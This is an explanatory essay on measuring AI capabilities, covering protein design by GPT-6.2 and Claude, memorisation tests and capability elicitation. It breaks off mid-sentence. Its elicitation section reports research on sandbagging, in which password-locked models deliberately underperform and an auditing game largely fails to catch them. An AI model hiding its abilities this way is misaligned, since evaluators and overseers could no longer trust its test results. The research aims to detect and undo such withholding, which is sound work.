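A protein is a chain of molecules called amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, and biologists give each one a letter, so a protein's sequence is a string of letters, often a few hundred long. The chain folds into a shape, called its structure, which databases also store as text, with a line for each atom that lists its name and three coordinates in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). A language model can write both the sequence and the structure, much as it can write a drawing in SVG.

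A short program can produce the simplest pieces of a structure. In an alpha helix, a very common one, each amino acid sits 100 degrees further round a central axis than the one before it, and 1.5 ångströms further along. The central carbon atom of amino acid number n is therefore at about

x = 2.3 cos(100°n),  y = 2.3 sin(100°n),  z = 1.5n

Neighbouring atoms are then √[(2 × 2.3 × sin 50°)² + 1.5²] ≈ 3.8 ångströms apart, as in real proteins. A model could learn these numbers from a textbook and check the spacing by running its own code.

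Designing a useful protein is much harder. Several such pieces have to pack together, the whole protein has to fit its target, and the sequence has to fold into that shape rather than another.

### Small proteins designed by GPT-6.2

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work this way. Designing a small binder, called a minibinder, usually takes four steps on a computer. The designer picks a place on the target, devises a shape that fits there, finds a sequence that should fold into that shape, and screens the candidates with a model that predicts how the two proteins will fit together. Specialised models exist for each of the last three steps, such as RFdiffusion for generating shapes.

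On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could do some of this work themselves. The models write reasoning and code "without calling specialized biology models to generate those designs", according to a sentence quoted in the original English in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). This claim covers only generating the designs, and specialised models did take part in other steps of the laboratory work.

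GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed minibinders for them. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35 (10.9%).

All five targets had at least one binder, but the successes were uneven. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 binders for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. More than half of the evidence comes from IL-17A, and the claim about TrkA depends on a single protein.

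Specialised models supplied the sequences, so the binders are evidence about the shapes GPT-6.2 designed, not about its ability to write sequences for them. As oaoage notes, specialised structure-prediction tools also narrowed down the candidates, so the study does not show that GPT-6.2 can design binders from start to finish.

The screening matters a good deal for interpreting the hit rate. Let p be the share of a model's designs that would bind, u the share of those binders that pass the screen, and v the share of non-binders that pass. The hit rate in the laboratory is then

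h = pu / [pu + (1 − p)v]

As an invented example, suppose that only 1% of the designs would bind, and that the screen keeps half of the binders and 4% of the rest. The laboratory would then see a hit rate of 11%. GPT-6.2's own success rate could therefore be far lower than 10.9%. To measure it, the researchers would have to test a random sample of unscreened designs. A cheaper control would be to run deliberately poor shapes through the same sequence and screening tools, which would show how many binders the tools produce without much help from the model.

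Onava also tested redesigned versions of proteins that already bind. GPT-6 models redesigned the three binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. For five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments (66%) kept their binding. These rates are much higher than 10.9% because the task is easier. The starting protein already has the right shape, and some changes to a loop don't disrupt binding. A comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much the model's choices contributed.

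### The comparison with RFdiffusion

RFdiffusion's original paper reported a hit rate of 19%, as 凤凰网 points out. That is about twice GPT-6.2's rate, but the two figures come from different experiments. A hit rate depends on the targets, the screen and how strong an interaction must be to count as a hit. The IL-17A results show how much the choice of target can change the total. A fair comparison would put shapes from both models through the same later steps.

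OpenAI compared its models with specialised ones in computer-based tests, as part of a set of 14 kinds of protein task. The table gives the main results.

| Task | OpenAI's model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a given structural feature | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Placing a small molecule on a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
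| Ranking variants by stability (score) | 0.57 (GPT-6.2) | 0.41 (GPT-5.6) |

The 43.7% in the first row comes from an unreleased research model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same benchmark, MotifBench. The best computational result and the laboratory binders come from different models, so they do not show that any one model both beats RFdiffusion and makes working proteins.

Predicting a whole structure from a sequence remained a weakness. This is a problem for a model that designs proteins alone, because it has to predict whether a new sequence will fold as intended. Coding agents showed a similar weakness on *Dream-Folding-Bench*, a benchmark that Zheng (2026) introduced in December. They predicted structures reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, but much worse when they could not. They were also barely better than chance at choosing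 the best of their own attempts.

An agent that can't tell which of its attempts are good loses most of the benefit of making several. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being good, ten independent attempts will include at least one good one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but an agent that picks among them at random will still succeed only 10% of the time. A specialised screen or a laboratory test can find the good attempt. An evaluator who scores only the agent's chosen answer to each problem will therefore underestimate what the same model could achieve with such a check.

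### What the models had already learned about proteins

oaoage reports that OpenAI acknowledges memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. The 93% score for placing small molecules is especially suspect because the right answers in such tests usually come from published structures, so a model may remember where a molecule sits instead of working it out.

Memorisation could also have helped in the laboratory. Four of the five targets (VEGF-A, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA) also appear in Anthropic's binder experiments, and Anthropic chose most of its targets because protein designers commonly use them as benchmarks. Published papers describe how other binders attach to such proteins. Even without copying a binder, GPT-6.2 could have benefited from knowing which part of the target other designers had used successfully.

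OpenAI's description of its method covers the tools the model used, not its training data. OpenAI earlier trained a separate model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences with added information about their evolution and function, but this doesn't establish what data GPT-6 was trained on. Unless OpenAI discloses the protein data in GPT-6's training, the new study shows that the model can design proteins without specialised generators, but not that it can do so without exposure to proteins in training.

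Outsiders can test whether a model was trained on some kinds of data. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the beginning of a protein and asked for the next amino acids. The test used 668 proteins from bacteria and related microbes, drawn from 167 little-studied protein families, none of which had a solved structure or more than three papers. Famous proteins would have been useless because papers print their sequences and most leading models can recite them.

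Each protein also had a shuffled copy, with the same letters in a random order. A model that has learned only which amino acids are common will do equally well on both. The difference in accuracy therefore measures what the model has learned about the order of amino acids in real proteins.

| Model | Real minus shuffled accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B, a protein model | 32.5 |
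| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |

Fable 5.2 named the right amino acid 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. The latest Claude models did better on protein families with more known members, as expected of models trained on sequences. They also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close earlier relative, so they had learned general patterns, not just individual entries. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained the models on sequences at scale, which is the most natural explanation.

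The low scores matter more for OpenAI's study, because they make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 learned protein design from a huge sequence database. But this test could not detect training on structure files, because none of its protein families has a solved structure. By design, it also excludes well-known proteins like OpenAI's targets. GPT-6.2 may therefore have had little training on sequences but still have trained on thousands of pages of text, and many lines of coordinates, about the proteins it designed for.

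### Ranking variants from the sequence alone

A simpler task shows what a general model can do with a sequence and no tools. The model receives a protein's sequence and a list of variants, each with a change such as one amino acid swapped for another. It ranks them by how well they should work, and the evaluator compares that order with laboratory measurements. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of variant i, and n is the number of variants, the Spearman correlation (without ties) is

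ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose the laboratory ranks five variants 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four ranks are off by one, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

In a test by Atharv Jayprakash that Tu cites, GPT-6 Astra ranked variants of one protein, SOD1, as well as ESM-2 did, a model trained on protein sequences. PG-LLM (2026), in which general models rank variants from sequence alone, found the same across many proteins. Yet GPT-6 Astra could hardly predict the next amino acid of an obscure protein, so ranking variants evidently doesn't require the knowledge of sequences which that task measures.

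A model may be able to do part of the task using ordinary chemistry. Many proteins have water-repelling amino acids on the inside, so replacing one of those with an electrically charged one usually does damage. A model could learn that rule from textbooks. It may also remember published results for some proteins. SOD1 is a risky example because mutations in it cause an inherited form of motor neurone disease and have been widely studied. To separate the use of chemical rules from recall, an evaluator should compare the model with a fixed table of which swaps tend to be harmful, and use measurements published after its training ended.

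The dispute over memory extends to structure prediction. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would, and monitored its reasoning for signs of memorisation. Such monitoring can catch a model that names the protein before it answers, but it can't rule out memorisation, because a model need not write down what it recalls. GPT-4's remark about the instruction manuals it had "seen" illustrates that a model's written explanation is a poor record of where its answer came from.

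The same caution applies to OpenAI's account of how its models design proteins. For IL-7Rα, GPT-6.2 proposed a way for the two proteins to interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support it. OpenAI takes the models' written reasoning as a sign that they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The code is better evidence than the written reasoning because anyone can run it and see whether it produces the shape, but a model can also write code that reproduces a solution it remembers.

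### Claude with specialised tools

Anthropic's binder campaigns had a higher hit rate and tested something different. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview had to design 30 binders for each target. Claude chose where to bind, then ran publicly available specialised models to generate shapes, write sequences and predict how the proteins would fit together. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins.

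The campaigns produced 354 binders from 1,320 designs and succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. When the models worked on all their targets in one 48-hour session, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% and Opus 4.8 had 22.6%. Anthropic calculated the usual rate as 10% to 15% from a public collection of designs.

The table shows who or what did each step in the two companies' experiments.

| Step | OpenAI's minibinders | Anthropic's campaigns |
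|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to bind | GPT-6.2, at least for IL-7Rα | Claude |
| Shape | GPT-6.2, with reasoning and code | Specialised models that Claude ran |
| Sequence | Specialised models | Specialised models that Claude ran |
| Screening | Specialised models | Specialised models that Claude ran |
| Laboratory work | Onava | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience |

OpenAI's result is evidence that a general model can devise a protein shape. In Anthropic's project, other models performed the hardest calculations, so its result is evidence that a general model can manage such a project. The hit rates therefore don't show that Claude knows more about protein shapes than GPT-6.2 does.

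Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, makes much the same objection to the headlines about Claude. Horsman argues that the model contributed by coordinating tools through ordinary language, which opens the work to people who aren't protein designers, and that it did not suddenly learn protein physics. This broadly fits the next-amino-acid test, in which Opus 4.8 showed only modest knowledge of sequences. The argument would be harder to make about Fable 5.2, which beat every open protein model in that test.

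Anthropic's prompt also gave Claude a good deal of human expertise. It was about 30,000 tokens long, and Horsman describes it as a guide to running a whole campaign, including which tools to use and which of their scores to trust. People gave no scientific guidance after the campaign started. To find out how much the prompt contributed, an evaluator could repeat the campaign with a one-page version or give the full prompt to a weaker model.

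When Mythos Preview worked on each target in a separate session, its hit rate rose to 35.1%. Concentrating on one problem may have helped, but so may the extra computing power. Each target had up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, whereas the combined session had 12,500 hours for all its targets, or roughly 900 each. The separate sessions also included two targets that the combined session left out, which could also have raised the rate.

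The test lacked a control in which a fixed script ran the same specialised models on the same targets, with the same computing power and no language model. If such a script reached 25%, Claude would have added convenience but few extra binders. Against RBX1, one of the targets, Mythos Preview reached 40%, compared with 3.7% for entrants in a public competition. This is a better comparison than the general figure of 10% to 15% because the target is the same, though the entrants may have differed widely in skill and resources.

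Anthropic credits Claude with too much in some of its interpretations. The company says that 15 binders containing beta sheets, which are harder to design than helices, demonstrate that Claude can reason about protein structure. Specialised models generated those shapes. Claude may have chosen the tools and settings well, but the binders alone can't show whether it reasoned about the structure.

Memorisation is a smaller worry here than in OpenAI's study. Anthropic required Claude to check that its designs were original, and included two targets from recent competitions. Successful designs for these two targets were unlikely to be in the training data or on the internet.

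The failures support only narrow upper limits on capability. Mythos Preview found no binder for TNFα, an immune protein that several expert groups had struggled with. Opus 4.8, the weaker model overall, designed several binders, and Anthropic doesn't know why. An evaluator who tested only the stronger model might have concluded that both would fail.

None of the 90 designs for another target, maltose-binding protein, produced confirmed binding. If each design has a probability q of binding, the chance of no binders is (1 − q)⁹⁰, which falls below 5% once q exceeds 3.3%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the hit rate on this target was below about 3% for these models and tools. A larger project might still find a binder this way. At a hit rate of 1%, 500 designs would have a 99% chance of including at least one.

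Whether an evaluator should count the tools depends on the purpose of the test. An estimate of what a user could do should include anything the user could download. That covers the specialised models Claude ran, which are publicly available, just as it covers the borrowed image encoder in the GLM-5.2 experiment. Anthropic considers protein design both potentially useful and potentially harmful, and kept the capability out of general access in Claude Fable 5.

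### Instrument files without the maker's software

A smaller experiment in the same Anthropic article shows what a model can do with only general tools. Claude Opus 5 received a short prompt and raw files from two laboratory instruments, but not the software that normally opens such files. One instrument measures the hydrogen atoms in a molecule, and the other separates a sample into its components and weighs their molecules.

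The format of the second file was undocumented, so Claude had to work out how it stored the data. Claude checked its reading by reproducing the totals that the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. It then found a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. With the other file, it first concluded that four peaks had disappeared after a chemical check, then corrected itself when a further test showed that only two had.

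This is a reading test like those with grids and digits, except that the model had to discover the encoding. Claude could use the totals to confirm its reading without knowing the laboratory's answer, and other evaluators could look for similar internal checks in unfamiliar data. But the experiment covered one routine sample, and many texts explain how such instruments work, so a file from a new kind of sensor would be a stronger test.

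### Programming a robot dog

Language models can also control robots by writing code. A robot's maker usually supplies software that turns a command such as "walk forward" into signals for the motors, so a model can direct the robot without calculating the force each joint needs. Success with such commands shows that a model can use the robot's controls and sensors, but it is little evidence that the model has learned from text how a body balances.

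In November 2025, Anthropic's Project Fetch compared two teams that programmed a robot dog, one with Claude and one without. It tested people using a model, so it measured something different from GPT-6.2's shapes or Claude's binder campaigns. If a team works faster with Claude, the gain may come from help with connecting the robot, reading its documentation or fixing errors, none of which requires knowledge of movement.

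Two teams are also too few to separate Claude's effect from the teams' own abilities. If researchers toss a coin to decide which team gets Claude, the team that would have been faster anyway gets it half the time, so even a large lead for the team with Claude would be weak evidence that Claude caused it. Counting the members individually doesn't solve this, because people on a team share their work. With eight teams, there are 70 ways to choose the four that use Claude. If they were chosen at random and Claude made no difference, those four would take the top four places only once in 70 times.

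To measure the model's own ability, an evaluator would have to let it control the robot without a team and vary how detailed its commands must be. If the model can guide the robot with "turn left" but fails when it has to set each joint's angle, the limit of its ability in that set-up lies between those two levels. Simulated practice, or an adapter trained on motor data, could still move that limit.

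## Whether elicitation recovers an ability known to be there

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the evaluator used the wrong prompt, tools or training. What an evaluator can conclude from a failure depends on how often the method misses abilities that exist. Suppose the evaluator begins by giving the model a probability p of having the ability, and the method misses a real ability with probability f. If the method finds nothing, and never finds abilities that aren't there, the probability becomes

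pf / (pf + 1 − p)

If p = 0.5, a negative result lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 5% when the method misses a present ability 5% of the time, but only to 33% when it misses one half the time.

To measure f, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. They get them by training a model to withhold something it can do. A password-locked model does its best when the prompt contains a password and imitates a weaker model when it doesn't. Other people, or other methods, then try to recover the ability without the password. If the model scores w when locked, u with the password and e after elicitation, the share recovered is

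r = (e − w) / (u − w)

A model that goes from 20% to 50%, when the password would have taken it to 60%, has recovered 75% of the withheld ability.

### Unlocking with a few demonstrations

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked small models on five tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, answering multiple-choice questions, and applying a series of simple functions to numbers. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the withheld performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model little to learn from. With enough good demonstrations, the models came close to their unlocked scores on every task except explaining errors.

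The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models overtook Llama 7B but stayed below their unlocked level, no matter how many demonstrations they received. Evaluators face the same problem in any modality where they can't produce good demonstrations.

If evaluators can recognise a good answer but not write one, they can use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own successful attempts. This recovered most of the coding ability, but only if the locked model already got some answers right. In one version, each round had 640 attempts, which would yield about six correct answers at a success rate of 1%, but only one every 16 rounds or so at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Text-only models start near zero on some tasks in other modalities, such as synthesising speech from waves, so reinforcement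 learning could fail there even if the model has most of the necessary knowledge.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist clever prompts, so their experiments are a poor test of prompting. Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting could recover some withheld abilities, but only fine-tuning recovered withheld coding ability. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, failed.

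### Editing the model's internal activity

Le and colleagues found that a different edit works. They compared a model's vectors when it answered honestly and when it withheld, and took v, a vector of length 1 that points from the withholding average to the honest one. They then replaced each vector h in a few chosen layers with

h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

where t is the typical value of h · v during honest answers. Steering shifts this value by a fixed amount, whereas the edit sets it exactly.

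In one small model, the value was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the value about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero, which is 29% of the way, recovered 26% of the withheld ability. An evaluator who tried only that setting could have concluded that the model had little ability to recover.

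The full edit recovered 94% to 101% of the withheld performance on school science questions in eleven locked models, as much as fine-tuning did. Adding random noise failed in all eleven. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the edit recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. The edit failed on a harder kind of lock, which changes the model's internal activity again at every step.

Le and colleagues had a large advantage in reaching these high figures, because they obtained the honest vectors for the eleven models by supplying the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who has the password doesn't need elicitation. That paper instead obtains approximately honest vectors by writing the start of the model's answer, which recovers part of the ability without demonstrations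 or training. The results of Le and colleagues therefore show that an edit can undo this kind of lock, but not how often an evaluator without the password would find the right edit.

### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested the evaluators as well as the methods. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which withheld abilities. Two of the other three had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to attract suspicion. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. The tasks covered reasoning, coding, science questions, noughts and crosses, and simple hacking challenges.

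| Phase | Methods | Time | Withholding models caught | Honest models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning as well | 80 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |

The team got one answer right in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than the 2.5 that tossing a coin for each model would give on average. The team was even suspicious of a model that was a copy of its own honest reference model, padded to look larger, because the team expected a model of that size to do better.

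Prompting misled the team most. Oak, one of the withholding models, held back 13 percentage points on the hacking challenges, and prompting raised its score by 8. But some honest models gained as much from prompts, including prompts unrelated to the task. Cedar, which withheld ability on many tasks, gained less than some honest models did.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task recovered everything that both models withheld. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak during the game, so Oak's result comes from a later analysis. Oak's score rose by about 35 points, nearly three times what it had withheld, so the demonstration must have done more than undo the lock. Some honest models also gained 10 points. The team kept the training checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation, so every gain is partly luck. Apart from the luck, the extra points are useful to an evaluator who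 wants to know the most a model can do, but they make it hard to tell whether a model was withholding anything.

Demonstrations of other tasks helped Cedar but did almost nothing for Oak. This seems to conflict with the results of Greenblatt and colleagues, whose models often recovered on all the locked tasks after training on one of them. The results probably differ because Oak's lock covered only the hacking challenges, so the demonstrated tasks were outside it. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training on a task outside the lock did little. An evaluator therefore can't assume that practice on easy text tasks will bring out a withheld ability in another modality.

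None of these experiments gives a precise error rate. A method that misses the ability in 78% of models would still succeed on both Cedar and Oak about 5% of the time, so at the 5% level those two successes rule out only miss rates above about 78%. For eleven successes in eleven models, the corresponding limit is 24%. Both limits assume that the test models resemble the ones evaluators will encounter, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that withhold abilities for their own reasons.

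### Withheld and unassembled abilities

A password-locked model could do the whole task before researchers locked it and still can when given the password, so fine-tuning only has to make the good answers the default again. In a modality it was never trained on, though, a model may never have had the whole ability. A text-only model may know what a harmonica is, how overtones add up and how to write Python, without ever having combined them to synthesise the sound of a harmonica.

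From the outside, the two cases can look the same. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to separate them by how much a model has to absorb from its training examples. Their measure is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

where ℓᵢ is the model's penalty on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average penalty on new examples. The penalty is the same as in ordinary training, expressed here in bits.

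Two hypothetical models answer questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both have a loss of 0.2 bits after 100 examples. The first reaches that loss after three examples, so its EDL is 3 × (2 − 0.2) = 5.4 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 and averages 1.1 bits, so its EDL is 100 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 90 bits. The first probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn most of it. However, a model also improves quickly at first when it is only learning the format of the answers.

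*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The effect of a given amount of training also depends on the model. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked examples of reasoning greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter model but produced small gains or even losses in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

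Fine-tuning is therefore likely to be less reliable and to need more data for unassembled abilities than experiments with locked models suggest. An evaluator who stops after ten demonstrations because ten were enough to unlock a locked model will tend to estimate too low an upper limit. There is some sign of this even among locked models, since in the function task, those that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. GLM-5.2, which nobody had locked, needed 1,000 extra examples to learn just one kind of comparison between pictures.

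The bias could go the other way for prompting. Cedar's training worked against the evaluators' prompts, but nothing suppresses an ability that a model just hasn't put together. A prompt that breaks the task into steps, or a tool that supplies a missing part, may be enough to complete the ability.

Evaluators could run a known-answer test closer to the case of interest by using a text-only model whose developer later released a version with vision. They would estimate from the early version alone how well the model could learn to see, then compare that estimate with the later version's score. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which gained image input four months after its release, would be a suitable subject. The later score would include everything the developer's extra training taught the model, and an upper limit has to cover all of that.

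### What tools and computation add

An evaluator also has to decide how many tokens a model may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from AISI, raised that limit for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
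| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual limit, by contrast, is very low, yet raising it produced almost no gain.

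Allowing a model to submit more than one answer added 6 to 17 points. But a run counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way to identify which one, so those gains are available only to someone who can recognise the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model received feedback after each attempt on whether it was right, and 9 points without that feedback.

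The effect is larger on hacking tasks, where a model can usually tell whether an attack has worked. Results on these tasks are often given as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes at a given rate, such as 80%. AISI found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The Decoder reports a similar result from Lyptus Research, where raising the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

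METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found much less to gain on its own tasks, which mostly involve software. It compared its general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. To allow for chance, METR recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the resamples, which is essentially no difference. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%, which is not a significant difference either. Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

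These findings are compatible with AISI's. METR started from a token limit three times as high as AISI's lowest and used different tasks and models from 2025. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. METR's comparison suggests that a competent general harness can match a specialised one when both give the model what the task requires. The 30-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups arose because one discarded the model's reasoning.

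Nearly all of these measurements concern text and code. For drawing, a better interface raised GPT-6 Astra's score far more than a larger revision budget did. When testing an untrained modality, an evaluator with limited money should probably try several encodings and tools before paying for longer runs with the first one.

### When an evaluator can stop

One sign that it is time to stop is that extra computation no longer helps. If y(B) is the score, in percentage points, with a limit of B tokens, McFadyen and colleagues estimate the remaining growth as

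g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

and treat the curve as flat if g is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. The last doubling must therefore have added less than 0.3 points. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so their scores there are lower limits.

The test is very sensitive to chance. Each TerminalBench curve comes from 430 runs, so one more success in the last doubling adds 0.23 points and two add 0.47, and a single run can decide whether the curve counts as flat. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one late success is enough to make the curve count as rising. A flat FrontierMath curve is also not strong evidence of a limit. If each run had a 5% chance of a late success, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 60 runs, and a higher chance if runs on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.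 Evaluators who want to stop on this basis need many more runs near the top of the range.

Even a well-measured flat curve applies only to the method that produced it, and performance may still improve later, as it did in the adapter training for the Qwen3 models. Before stopping, an evaluator should check that the whole procedure can find an ability known to be there. For drawing, the evaluator could run the same harness and judge on a model that draws well. For fine-tuning, the evaluator could lock a copy of the model under test on a related task and ask a colleague to recover the ability. If the colleague fails, the procedure isn't good enough to support a claim about the model's limit. Success is weaker evidence about the procedure, because an ability the model hasn't assembled is harder to bring out than a locked one.

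People who try many prompts and keep the best will partly be selecting for luck. METR's guidelines (2024) help with this by having evaluators refine their methods on one set of tasks and take the score from another. The aim is to measure what a model could do after plausible further improvement, not just what it can do on the day. Because a test can't include improvements that come later, METR also suggests adding a safety margin in its example protocol (2024). For an untrained modality, the margin should allow for someone fitting an adapter.

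The amount of elicitation effort needed depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether their elicitation is as thorough as that of the potential misusers they are worried about. By this standard, an evaluator concerned about a lone amateur could stop after good prompts, public tools and a modest token budget, while one concerned about a well-funded group with the model's weights would have to include serious fine-tuning. The evaluator would need to retest the amateur's case regularly, because if token prices fall to a tenth, the same money buys a run ten times as long.

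## Arguing that a dangerous ability is absent

A developer may argue that a model needs no special safeguards against some kind of misuse because the model couldn't help with it. This is called an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists inability as one of four grounds for calling an AI system safe. The argument is attractive because, if it is sound, safety doesn't depend on refusals or filters that a user might get round.

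### From a harm to a test

Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for such arguments in the same year, using cyber attacks as their case. The reasoning has roughly this form:

1. To cause the harm with the model's help, someone would need the model to do task T.
2. Any model that can do T can also do an easier test task, P.
3. The model fails P, despite serious attempts at elicitation.
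4. The model therefore can't do T, and can't help to cause the harm.

The second premise is false if P is harder than T. For example, BAGEL's failure to produce an invented name would prove nothing if the misuser already had a shortlist for it to choose from. The third premise depends on the quality of the elicitation, which is hard to establish because known methods miss some abilities.

The first premise usually fails when a channel is untested. Suppose T is the task of working out from a photograph why a cell culture died, and the model accepts only text. The user could type a description of the dish or have another model describe the photograph, so the lack of image input doesn't show that the model can't help. All eight models that Lu and colleagues tested on sound did better with written descriptions of recordings than with the recordings themselves.

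An argument that a dangerous ability is absent has to cover every channel, because it fails if the model reaches the level of concern through any one of them. The same is true of elicitation methods.

### A procedure for testing each channel

Evaluators should name the harmful outcome and set the threshold before they see any results. "The model is good at biology" is too vague to test, but evaluators can use a harmless culture to test whether an untrained person with the model's help can rescue a failed culture as often as a trained technician.

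Next, they list every encoding and tool that could lead to the outcome. For the failed culture, the list might begin like this:

| Channel | What the model receives | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | The photograph | The same question without the photograph |
| Human description | A few sentences from an untrained person | A description of a different dish |
| Second model | A vision-language model's description | The second model working alone |
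| Measurements | Cell counts and sizes from imaging software | The same figures, shuffled between dishes |
| Adapter | The photograph, through an added image encoder | A blank picture through the same encoder |

The person who writes the description has to be untrained, because an expert would know which details matter and would do the hardest part of the diagnosis by mentioning them.

Each channel then needs a serious attempt, with tools, several rounds of feedback and more than one budget. Comparing results across budgets shows whether performance is still rising at the largest one. Evaluators should also try several combinations of tools, because adding a tool can lower a score, as drawing did for GPT-4o on a square grid.

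Controls serve a different purpose here than in research on what models learn. If a model diagnoses the culture equally well without the photograph, it doesn't need the picture, but the help it gives is just as real. Subtracting the blind baseline from the score would therefore understate the danger. Contamination can only raise a score, so a low score on contaminated questions is still good evidence of low ability. A high score calls for a second test with new questions, to show whether the model can help only with well-known problems.

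Evaluators with the model's weights or the developer's cooperation should also fine-tune the model on harmless examples of similar work. If they have neither, their conclusion can't cover anyone who has either one.

Finally, the evaluators state the limit together with its conditions. For the failed culture, a complete statement might read: "With Python, a second model to describe photographs and up to 10 million tokens per case, but without fine-tuning, the model failed in all 90 independent cases in each of four channels." The evaluators have to test again when those conditions change.

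### How many failures are enough

The calculation behind the 3% limit for the 90 failed protein designs works for any channel. If the model succeeds with probability q on each of n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit is the value of q at which the chance of no successes falls to 5%:

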